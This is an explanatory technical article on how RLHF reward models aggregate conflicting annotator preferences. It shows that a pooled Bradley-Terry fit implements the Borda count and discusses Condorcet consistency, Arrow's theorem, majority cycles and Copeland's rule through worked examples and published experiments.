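# Combining many people's pairwise preferences into one reward function: voting rules, annotator weights and the influence of past data

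## From many people's comparisons to one reward function

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. It is mainly used today for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. People look at two answers to the same question and say which they prefer. A second model learns from those choices to score any answer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. The method suits aims that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a helpful tone. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its fame to the release of ChatGPT and describes it as one component of modern post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The other components are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable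 rewards, for tasks whose answers a program can check.

The people who make these judgements often disagree, but the learned reward function gives each answer a single score. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective judgement. It dates back to the eighteenth century, when Borda and Condorcet analysed rules for elections. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys a growing body of research that applies the theory to RLHF.

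### How comparisons become a trained model

A prompt x is the text a user sends, and a response y is a text the model could send back. Training starts from a language model that already follows instructions. The developer draws two responses from it, shows them to a person, the annotator, and records which one the annotator calls better. Each such record is called a label. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes an early commercial case with about 40 contractors and some 33,000 prompts for the comparison stage. The contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

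The reward function, or reward model, is a learned function r(x, y) that assigns one number to each response, higher meaning better. To link such numbers to labels, developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) is the chance that an annotator prefers response y₁ to response y₂ on prompt x, and exp is the exponential function. The logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) turns any number into a probability. The chance is 50% when the two rewards are equal, about 73% when y₁'s reward is one unit higher, and about 95% when it is three units higher.

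The developer then looks for the reward function that makes the recorded labels most probable. In practice this means minimising the logistic loss:

L(r) = − Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The sum Σ runs over all labels, log is the natural logarithm, y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ is the other one. A label adds 0.11 to the loss if the reward function gave it a 90% chance and 2.30 if the chance was 10%, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss.

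The formula doesn't identify the annotator. This is a pooled fit, in which all labels go into one sum and count equally. An annotator who gives ten times as many labels therefore supplies ten times as many terms. Small engineering decisions can change how much each label counts. The InstructGPT team treated all pairs from one ranking as a single training item and averaged the loss over them, because shuffling the pairs into one dataset led the reward model to overfit. As a side effect, a ranking of nine responses counted no more than a ranking of four.

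Only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt matter. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that training aims for. Rewards therefore have no natural zero, and the labels give no basis for comparing a score of 2 on one prompt with a score of 2 on another.

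The last stage changes the language model itself. A policy, written π(y | x), is a model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

E[r(x, y)] is the average reward when prompts come from the training set and responses come from π. The reference policy, π_ref, is usually the supervised model this stage started from. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses from π. It is zero when the two policies coincide and positive otherwise, and training averages it over prompts as well. The coefficient β is positive, and a larger β penalises differences from the reference policy more strongly. (Halpern and colleagues write 1/β instead, so a larger β in their paper means a weaker penalty.) Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because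 the reward function is accurate only near the kind of responses it was fitted on, and because an unpenalised policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

If the policy could take any shape at all, this problem would have an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses y, and it only makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof starts by dividing the objective by −β, which turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. That average equals the KL divergence between π and the policy in the formula, minus log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, the average is smallest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when the two policies are the same.

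Training thus multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that rises with the response's reward. Suppose the reference policy gives response A a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative, B, a probability of 0.2, and B's reward is one unit higher. At β = 1, training raises B's probability to about 0.40, so A is still more likely. At β = 0.1, B's probability rises above 0.99. The trained policy therefore reflects the reference policy's tendencies as well as the annotators' preferences.

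Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. They solve the closed form for r and substitute the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, where Z(x) cancels. The reward function is then implicit in the policy. The loss is still one sum over everybody's labels, so the question of how those labels combine remains.

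### Noise around one truth, or real conflict

Annotators often disagree. In the InstructGPT project, they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who supplied no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, the researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time when comparing four texts at once. They noted that their queries had no clear right answer, especially when the outputs were similar.

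Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, describe two ways to interpret disagreement among votes. In the first, some candidates are better than others regardless of what voters think, and each vote is a noisy estimate of this quality. In the second, voters simply have different preferences, there is no underlying quality to estimate, and voting is meant to find a compromise. The first view goes back to Condorcet, who modeled voters as ranking any two candidates correctly with a fixed probability above one half.

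The logistic loss belongs to the noise view because minimizing it gives a maximum likelihood estimate of a single hidden reward function, with the logistic function as the model of error. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) write that RLHF assumes a ground-truth reward that human preferences reflect, up to noise. Halpern and colleagues observe that annotators are interchangeable under this assumption.

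If the supposition holds, fitting one reward is purely an estimation problem. There is a right answer, more labels bring the fit closer to it, and it doesn't matter whose labels they are, provided that everyone errs in the same way. But when annotators want different things, more labels only give a more precise measure of the split. If 60% of people prefer one response and 40% the other, one response will still end up with the higher reward however many labels are collected, and no fact about the responses settles which one it should be. The method of combining the labels determines the result. In that sense the fit is a collective choice, like an election, even if the developer never thought of it as one. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues call this implicit aggregation "rather intransparent or flawed".

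An agreement rate alone does not show whether annotators disagree because they make mistakes or because they hold different views. Suppose that every InstructGPT comparison had a right answer and that each annotator found it independently with probability p. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so an agreement rate of 72.6% means that p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726, and p is about 0.84. Now suppose that nobody made mistakes, but 84% of annotators held one view and 16% the opposite view on every pair. Two annotators picked at random from a large pool would agree just as often. Distinguishing the two cases requires tracking individual annotators across many labels to see whether the same ones are always in the minority, and a pooled fit does not use that information.

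You also can't tell from the form of the calculation whether it is meant as an estimate of the truth or as an election. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that every scoring rule, meaning any rule that awards points by rank and adds them up, is the maximum likelihood estimate under some model of noise, so the same arithmetic can serve either purpose.

In practice both kinds of disagreement occur, probably in the same dataset. Halpern and colleagues grant that the standard method has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree, but add that in many other contexts ideas of correct behaviour differ across backgrounds and cultures. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguous wording and subjective interpretation alongside plural values as sources of disagreement. It cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 participants from 75 countries, which found that preferences about AI behaviour are subjective and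 depend on context. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the possibility that some labels reflect no underlying preference and exist only because somebody asked the question. Such a label is neither an error about the truth nor really a vote. The paper argues that one should find out how much signal a label carries before asking how to aggregate it. That order seems right, but aggregation would still be a problem after the empty labels were removed, because some people hold settled and opposite views.

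### Voting and reward learning compared

If fitting a reward function is a collective choice, the vocabulary of elections applies to it, though not perfectly. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares the two settings, and most of the table below comes from that paper.

| In an election | In reward learning | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Annotators | Annotators may not represent the wider population |
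| Candidates | Responses | An election has a short, fixed list; the possible responses are unbounded |
| Ballots | Labels | A ballot often ranks every candidate; a label covers two responses, and each annotator sees few |
| Outcome: one or more winners | Outcome: a reward function, and then a policy | The reward function has to score prompts and responses that nobody compared |

Because ballots are sparse and no rule ensures that particular annotators judge particular responses, two people with opposite views may never see the same pair. The data then contain no direct record of their disagreement.

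The candidates are also less obvious than in an election. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues consider several options, including all possible settings of a network's parameters (which they dismiss as intractable), the few responses an annotator sees, every possible response, and probability distributions over responses. Dai and Fleisig treat each pair of prompt and response as one candidate, because a single function must score all the pairs. Halpern and colleagues mostly fix one prompt and treat the possible responses to it as the candidates. This choice is easier to analyse and isolates the conflict between people from everything else that happens in training.

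The type of outcome also differs. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, distinguishes a social choice function, which returns one winner, from a social welfare function, which returns a ranking of all the alternatives. A reward function is closer to a social welfare function, but it also specifies how far apart the alternatives are. In the closed form above, those distances determine how much probability each response receives.

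Halpern and colleagues note that a learned reward must generalise from the responses that annotators judged to other responses, from the chosen prompts to other prompts, and from the annotators to a broader population of users. The InstructGPT team tested a limited version of the last. They split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and found that these models predicted the remaining group's labels with 69.6% accuracy, slightly below the 72.4% for the groups used in training. But all of these annotators had passed the same screening test, so the result is weak evidence about the general public. Dai and Fleisig distinguish generalisation from aggregation and say that RLHF research has focused almost exclusively on generalisation.

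When preferences conflict, the choice of aggregation rule can determine the winner. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with 23 voters and three candidates, X, Y and Z, where three rules pick different winners from the same ballots. Four voters rank the candidates X, Y, Z; four rank them X, Z, Y; nine rank them Y, Z, X; four rank them Z, X, Y; and two rank them Z, Y, X. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so Z wins with 25 points, ahead of Y with 24 and X with 20. Instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and transfers its six ballots to the next candidate on each, so X beats Y by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs, which uses head-to-head majorities, elects Y.

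### Five annotators and three responses

Suppose a user asks a mildly risky question and five annotators rank three responses. Response A answers in full, B answers in part and adds a warning, and C declines to answer. Three annotators rank A over B over C, and the other two rank B over C over A. All five understand the task, work carefully and would give the same rankings if asked again.

Let w be the share of the total weight that the first three annotators hold. If all five annotators count equally, w is 3/5, or 0.6. If each label counts equally, w depends on how many labels each person gave.

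| Comparison | Weighted share that prefers the first response | At w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | w | 60% |
| A against C | w | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 100% |

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote. At w = 0.6, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so A is the Condorcet winner. Some groups have no Condorcet winner. Among the 23 voters above, 12 prefer X to Y, 13 prefer Y to Z and 15 prefer Z to X, so each candidate loses to one of the others.

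No Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce the shares in the last column. A 60% share corresponds to a reward lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A would need that lead over both B and C, so B and C would have equal rewards and the model would predict an even split between them, but all five annotators prefer B to C. Collecting more labels from the same people would not help, because the shares would stay the same. Minimising the loss spreads the misfit over the three pairs and still ranks A, B and C. When annotators compare all three pairs equally often and each response's score can vary freely, that ranking follows the Borda count rather than the head-to-head majorities that make A the Condorcet winner.

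## What fitting one reward to pooled comparisons computes

The pooled fit ranks responses by their Borda scores for any group of annotators, as long as every response can have its own reward score. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a rival drawn from the comparison distribution, which the developer uses to pick the responses that annotators see. Because the Borda score averages over rivals, a response can win every head-to-head vote and still get a lower reward than a response it beats.

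### The proof

Fix one prompt and a finite list of responses. Let D(y) be the chance that a draw from the comparison distribution gives response y, and let P(y ≻ z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z. A tie counts as half a win for each side, so P(y ≻ y) = 1/2. The Borda score is

Borda(y) = Σ_z D(z) · P(y ≻ z)

If D is uniform, this score ranks responses exactly as the Borda count does.

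The proof requires an idealised setting, which Halpern and colleagues adopt to separate aggregation from the rest of training. The developer has unlimited labels and therefore knows P(y ≻ z) exactly for every pair. Each response's score can be changed without affecting the others. Both responses in a comparison are drawn independently from D, and every pair goes to the same mix of annotators.

With unlimited labels, the logistic loss becomes an average over pairs, the population loss:

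L(r) = − Σ_y Σ_z D(y) · D(z) · P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))

Now change the reward of a single response y and see how the loss responds. The slope of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t). The reward r(y) appears in the terms where y wins and in the terms where y loses. Adding both kinds, and using the fact that P(y ≻ z) and P(z ≻ y) sum to one, gives the derivative

∂L/∂r(y) = D(y) · Σ_z D(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)]

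The square bracket holds the win rate that the model predicts for y against z, minus the actual win rate. At the minimum, r*, this derivative is zero for every response. Dividing by D(y), which is positive for any response that annotators can see, leaves the first-order condition:

Σ_z D(z) · σ(r*(y) − r*(z)) = Borda(y)

The best fit therefore gets each response's average win rate exactly right, even when it gets the individual pairs wrong.

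The last step is to show that rewards and Borda scores rank responses in the same order. Define f(t) = Σ_z D(z) · σ(t − r*(z)), the average win rate that the model would predict for a response with reward t. Every term rises with t, so f does too. By the first-order condition, Borda(y) = f(r*(y)), with the same f for every response, so the two orders match. The theorem establishes only the order, and the gaps between rewards are not proportional to the gaps between Borda scores.

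The proof also assumes that the loss reaches its minimum at finite rewards. If all annotators put one response first, the loss keeps falling as that response's reward grows without limit. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, credit Ford (1957) with the exact condition for a finite solution. When annotators compare every pair, the condition is that no group of responses wins every comparison against all the rest. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, avoid the problem by adding a small penalty on large rewards. With uniform comparisons, the penalty adds a multiple of t to f, and f still rises, so the ranking result holds.

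Real reward models violate the theorem's assumptions. A neural network uses the same parameters to score all responses, and annotators see only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. The theorem describes the reward function that minimizes the loss under its assumptions, and a trained reward model may differ from it.

### The result before language models

The mathematics is much older than RLHF. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) credits Ernst Zermelo with introducing the model that Bradley and Terry later formalised. Zermelo published it in 1929 as a way to rate the players in a tournament. His procedure, as *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling* (2023) presents it, starts from a guess at each player's strength s and repeatedly replaces it:

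new s_j = W_j / Σ_k [C_jk / (s_j + s_k)]

W_j is the number of games player j won, and C_jk is the number of games between j and k. When the strengths stop changing, multiplying out gives W_j = Σ_k C_jk · s_j/(s_j + s_k), so each player's actual wins equal their expected wins under the model. Substituting s = exp(r) gives the first-order condition above. Zermelo proved that the procedure converges to the maximum likelihood estimate, given suitable data, and Ford proved it independently in 1957.

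Halpern and colleagues trace the same identity through Bradley and Terry, Ford, Daniels and Jech, all of whom assumed that the outcomes follow a Bradley-Terry model. Under that assumption the choice of voting rule hardly matters, because the true reward, the head-to-head majorities and the Borda scores all produce the same order. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) stated the result in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan and colleagues carried it over to RLHF, where the Bradley-Terry assumption fails because annotators disagree. By 2026 the result was a standard observation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) states that preference-learning objectives implement Borda even when their designers mean to stay neutral about aggregation.

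### The fit for the five annotators

In the running example, three annotators rank A (the full answer) over B (the partial answer) over C (the refusal), and two rank B over C over A. The first three hold a share w of the total weight. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison uniformly, so a given response is paired with each of the three, including itself, a third of the time. Pairing a response with itself counts as a tie.

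| Response | Borda score | At w = 0.6 | At w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1/2 + w + w)/3 | 0.567 | 0.633 |
| B | (1/2 + (1 − w) + 1)/3 | 0.633 | 0.600 |
| C | (1/2 + (1 − w) + 0)/3 | 0.300 | 0.267 |

At w = 0.6 the reward ranks B first, although A wins both of its head-to-head votes. This is because B beats C unanimously while A beats C only 60 to 40, and that difference outweighs A's direct win over B. A overtakes B when 1/2 + 2w > 5/2 − w, or w > 2/3. When w is between 1/2 and 2/3, A is the Condorcet winner but the pooled fit ranks it second.

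Solving the first-order condition at w = 0.6 gives rewards of about 1.55 for B and 1.24 for A, with C's reward arbitrarily set to 0. These rewards predict the following shares.

| Comparison | Actual share for the first response | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is off by about 18 percentage points, and the model predicts the wrong winner between A and B. But the errors cancel for each response, so A's two shares add up to 120% in both columns.

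B's lead over A is only 0.31, but the last stage of training can magnify it. If the reference policy gives all three responses equal probability, the trained policy at β = 1 gives B a probability of 51%, A 38% and C 11%. At β = 0.1, B gets about 95%, and A, the answer that most annotators prefer, gets only about 5%.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward function, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator was following, the day of the week, or momentary errors of judgement. Formally, a response y has utility u(y, z), where z is the hidden context, and the developer sees only how often y beats a rival as z varies.

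Pooling produces an average because the loss depends on the labels only through these shares. If three annotators choose A over B and two choose B over A, the reward function gets the same prompt and the same two texts in all five cases. Nothing in its input can explain the disagreement, so it can only fit one difference in reward between A and B for everybody.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the fit scores each response by averaging, over annotators, the fraction of responses that each annotator ranks below it, with the response itself counted as half. In the running example, the first three annotators each contribute 0.833 to A, 0.5 to B and 0.167 to C. The other two each contribute 0.167 to A, 0.833 to B and 0.5 to C. Averaging over all five gives the scores in the table.

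These fractions depend on rank alone, so they leave out how much an annotator cares. In the paper's invented example, a chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a minority depends on that information. The pooled reward favours leaving it out, which greatly harms the minority to spare the majority a small annoyance. Pairwise labels alone generally don't reveal that difference in stakes, so a developer who wants to maximise average benefit needs other information.

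Pooling also hides the individual rankings behind the comparisons. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses B, A, C and a second ranks them C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly, and A is everyone's second choice. If the rankings were A, B, C and C, B, A, every pair would still split evenly, but B would be everyone's second choice. No method that uses only the pooled shares can distinguish the two groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that Borda, up to rescaling, is the only rule awarding points by rank that one can calculate from pooled shares. Rules based on head-to-head majorities can also be calculated from the shares. In the running example, the shares contain all the information needed to pick A, but the logistic loss picks B. Many developers replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. Halpern and colleagues point out that this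 turns the fit into a different rule, Copeland's.

### An experiment with conflicting instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues first checked the theorem on artificial data. Their alternatives were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, the utility of a number was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin flip, so the average was still the number itself. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda scores and departed widely from the average utilities. For example, 0.9 and 0.4 have the same Borda score, because 0.9 ranks near the top for one outcome of the coin and near the bottom for the other.

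They then tested language models on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Half its labels record which of two chatbot responses is more helpful and honest, and the other half record which is less harmful. A reward model trained on both halves isn't given the standard used for each label. The conflict between the standards had little visible effect at first, because the harmlessness half consisted mostly of prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, and the models could infer the standard from the prompt. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the original human label, it agreed with that label 63% of the time.

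All the reward models were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. One test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each jailbreak had one safe and one harmful response, and the test measured how often a reward model scored the harmful one higher. The other test measured how often a model's scores matched human judgements of helpfulness on harmless prompts.

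"Distributional Preference Learning" compares ordinary reward models with its own method of that name, which gives each response a probability distribution over possible utilities instead of one number. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the predicted chance that y beats z is Φ((μ_y − μ_z)/√(s_y² + s_z²)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If a response wins about half the time against both weak and strong rivals, a wide distribution fits its record better than a single middling score. A second, categorical version spreads probability over ten fixed utility levels. A developer can rank responses cautiously by using the 1st percentile of each distribution instead of its mean.

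| Labels and method | Scores the harmful response higher | Agrees with humans on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, ordinary | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, ordinary | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, normal distribution, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both, normal distribution, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, categorical, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

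Pooling the helpfulness and harmlessness labels produced a reward model that scored the harmful response higher in a quarter of cases. The new method's improvement came from its cautious ranking, since it did worse than the ordinary method when it ranked responses by their mean utility. The new method also detected the conflict between the two sets of labels without prior information about it. The visible text explained less of the variation in utility when the labels were combined. In the version that uses a normal distribution, the share explained was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the combination. In the categorical version, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

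This is limited evidence about deployed chatbots. The experiments tested reward models but no chatbot trained on them, much of the conflict had to be manufactured, and the models date from 2023. Almost any form of averaging would also produce a rate between those of the two single-standard models, so the artificial data are better evidence for Borda in particular.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. It proves that with unlimited data and a policy that can represent any distribution over responses, the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) is highest for the response with the highest Borda score.

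### Compromise and blandness

The usual argument for Borda is that it finds compromises. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring widely acceptable responses and ranking polarising ones lower. Response B fits this description because no annotator ranks it last, while two of the five rank A last. In this example, the two-thirds threshold works like a supermajority requirement for the polarising answer, and many people would accept one for a product that serves everyone.

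Borda's tendency to favor compromises is weaker than its reputation suggests. If the two minority annotators ranked C over B over A, B would be everyone's second choice, the textbook compromise, but A would still win with a Borda score of 0.567 to B's 0.5. B wins in the original example only because two people rank it first. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) gives a similar case, in which the candidates are strategies a model could use and the voters are user queries. The strategy that comes second on all three queries has the highest total utility, but Borda picks the one that comes first on two of them.

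Borda favors compromise responses more strongly when there are more alternatives. Among ten responses, one that everyone ranks second scores 0.85, while one that 60% rank first and 40% rank last scores 0.59. How much Borda favors compromise therefore depends on which other responses the developer includes.

The most direct objection is that Borda can overrule a majority. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use the same five-person pattern as their running example, with colours for responses. The colour that three of the five like best gets 6 points and loses to one with 7. They find this counterintuitive and argue that a model should return whatever a majority ranks first. A defender of Borda can reply that three against two is a thin majority and that the two may have much more at stake, but this is speculative because the labels don't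 record stakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which Borda overrules a majority and also picks an option with lower average utility. The first option gives 60% of people a utility of 10 and the rest nothing. The second gives 90% a utility of 3 and the others 1, and the third gives everyone 2. The first option wins both its majority votes and has the highest average utility, 6 against 2.8 and 2, but the second has the higher Borda score, 0.60 against 0.57. Any case for the second option would have to rest on the 40% who get nothing from the first.

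Critics also say that Borda favors bland responses, since one that everyone finds tolerable can beat a distinctive one that some people love and others dislike. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion" and illustrate it with three equally common types of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third mildly prefers medium length. Average reward is higher for short and long summaries, but Borda ranks medium first. The effect in this example is tiny, with Borda scores of 0.502 for medium and 0.499 for the other two, and a fitted reward gap of about 0.013. Even at β = 0.1, training a model that initially produces all three lengths equally often would make medium summaries only about 14% more likely than either alternative.

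The same authors look for the effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treat the four possible answers, from "very likely" to "not at all likely", as candidates and estimate rewards for three political groups. Borda puts the third answer first, although no group ranks it first, while average reward favours "not at all likely". The data are real, but respondents were describing their own plans, not choosing an answer for everyone. The survey therefore shows that the two rules can diverge on realistic distributions of opinion, but it provides little evidence of how often they do so in chatbot training.

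Borda also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the three annotators who favour A falsely ranked B below C, B's score would fall from 0.633 to 0.433 and A would win. The reward model would also learn from their false labels, which rate a harmless partial answer below a refusal.

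## Which voting axioms a learned reward can satisfy

In social choice theory, an axiom is a property that a voting rule should have whatever the votes turn out to be. Axioms apply to a reward function once one reads it as a ranking, from the highest reward to the lowest. Three of them recur in research on RLHF:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every annotator prefers y to z, then y gets the higher reward.
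- **Condorcet consistency:** if there is a Condorcet winner, it gets the highest reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the head-to-head majorities fit together into one ranking of all the responses, the rewards follow that ranking from top to bottom.

Neither Condorcet consistency nor pairwise majority consistency implies the other. Condorcet consistency constrains only first place, while pairwise majority consistency constrains the whole ranking. But if the majority preferences among the lower options form a cycle, only Condorcet consistency still applies.

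The pooled fit satisfies Pareto optimality as long as every response can have its own reward, because it then ranks responses by Borda score. If everyone prefers y to z, anyone who prefers z to some rival must also prefer y to that rival. So y does at least as well as z against every rival and also beats z, which gives it a higher Borda score. In the running example, all five annotators prefer B (the partial answer) to C (the refusal), and B's score exceeds C's by a third whatever the weight w.

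The same fit violates both majority axioms. At w = 0.6, the majorities give the ranking A, B, C, but the fitted rewards give B, A, C. The annotators in the example compare all pairs equally often, so uneven data do not cause the violation.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from his book *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one collective ranking. In its standard form it says that, with at least three alternatives and finitely many voters, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

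- If everyone prefers y to z, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of y and z depends only on how each voter orders y and z.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

A reward function ranks responses completely and without contradiction, so the theorem covers any method that derives a reward from annotators' rankings. It applies even though rewards are numerical, because the method calculates the numbers from the rankings. Using a larger network doesn't change this. The pooled fit violates the second condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, because whether A outranks B depends on where annotators place C.

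Under Arrow's theorem, a reward function can still satisfy Pareto optimality and respect majorities. Some rules satisfy all three axioms in the list at the top of this section, though they too give up independence. Every rule fails at least one of Arrow's conditions on some possible set of rankings, but not necessarily on every dataset. Majority voting could meet all the conditions if annotators' rankings always had a suitable structure, for example when an odd number of annotators judge responses by length alone and each prefers responses closer to their own ideal length. Arrow's framework also excludes information about how strongly people feel, so a method that could measure and compare strengths of preference would fall outside it.

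Papers on RLHF sometimes cite Arrow for claims that don't need his theorem. For example, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites him among its sources for the claim that no single reward can fit comparisons that form a cycle. The claim is correct, but it follows from a much older and simpler observation by Condorcet.

### Majority cycles

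Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each annotator is consistent. If three annotators rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so there is no Condorcet winner.

A Bradley-Terry reward matches a two-thirds majority exactly only if the preferred response leads by log 2, or about 0.69. The three leads around the cycle would have to add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, but for any reward function the differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair. This doesn't violate either majority axiom, because neither applies here.

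*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues that, with only three annotators, the chance of a cycle somewhere among the responses approaches one as the number of responses grows. Such results depend on a model of where rankings come from. In the simplest model, each annotator's ranking is independent and uniformly random. Three annotators can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, a chance of 1 in 18. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate triples, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or about 44%. With 150 responses it is at least 94%.

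Adding annotators has a much smaller effect. With three responses and random rankings, the chance of a cycle rises from 5.6% with three annotators to a limit of about 8.8% as their number grows, according to a formula that Guilbaud published in 1952.

Uniformly random rankings probably exaggerate the problem of cycles. Two annotators with such rankings would agree on half of all pairs, whereas the InstructGPT annotators agreed on 72.6%. A cycle in a long list also may not matter much. If three responses beat each other in a cycle and a fourth beats them all, the fourth is still the Condorcet winner.

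### Fitting to majority labels

The fit respects majorities if the developer first replaces the labels on each pair with the majority's choice. This turns the Borda rule into Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in head-to-head majority votes. A response's win rate against each rival is then either 1 or 0, so with uniform comparisons its Borda score rises with the number of rivals it beats. In the running example, the scores become 0.83 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.17 for C for any w above one half.

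Copeland's rule satisfies all three axioms when rewards are unrestricted. A Condorcet winner beats every other response, so it alone has the most wins. If the majorities form a ranking of m responses, the first has m − 1 wins, the second has m − 2, and so on down to zero, so ordering the responses by wins gives the same ranking. If everyone prefers y to z, then y beats z and everything that z beats, so y has more wins.

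The replacement discards information about minorities. The running example becomes indistinguishable from five people who all rank A, B, C, even though two of its annotators rank A last. The unanimous preference for B over C also looks the same as the 60–40 preference for A over B. If the same people are outvoted on every pair, their labels have no effect, whereas in the pooled fit they can change the result, as they do when B wins. The size of the rewards also loses its meaning. In the example, A now wins every comparison, so its reward has no finite best value, and the final gap depends on when training stops or on any penalty for large rewards.

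Xiao and colleagues use the connection with Copeland to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite failing so many axioms. They argue that usually only one annotator labels each pair, so the data already consist of ones and zeros, and the fit gives the highest reward to the Condorcet winner if there is one. But the Condorcet winner in the recorded labels may not be the response that a majority of annotators would choose. Suppose that, in the running example, each pair gets one label from an annotator drawn independently at random. A wins both of its recorded comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. B wins both of its comparisons with probability 40%, and in the remaining 24% of cases the three labels form a cycle. A, the majority's favourite, is therefore less likely than B to be the recorded winner. And when a reward model learns from thousands of similar prompts, each with one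 label from a different person, it averages over people, much as the pooled fit does.

### Rewards restricted to a feature space

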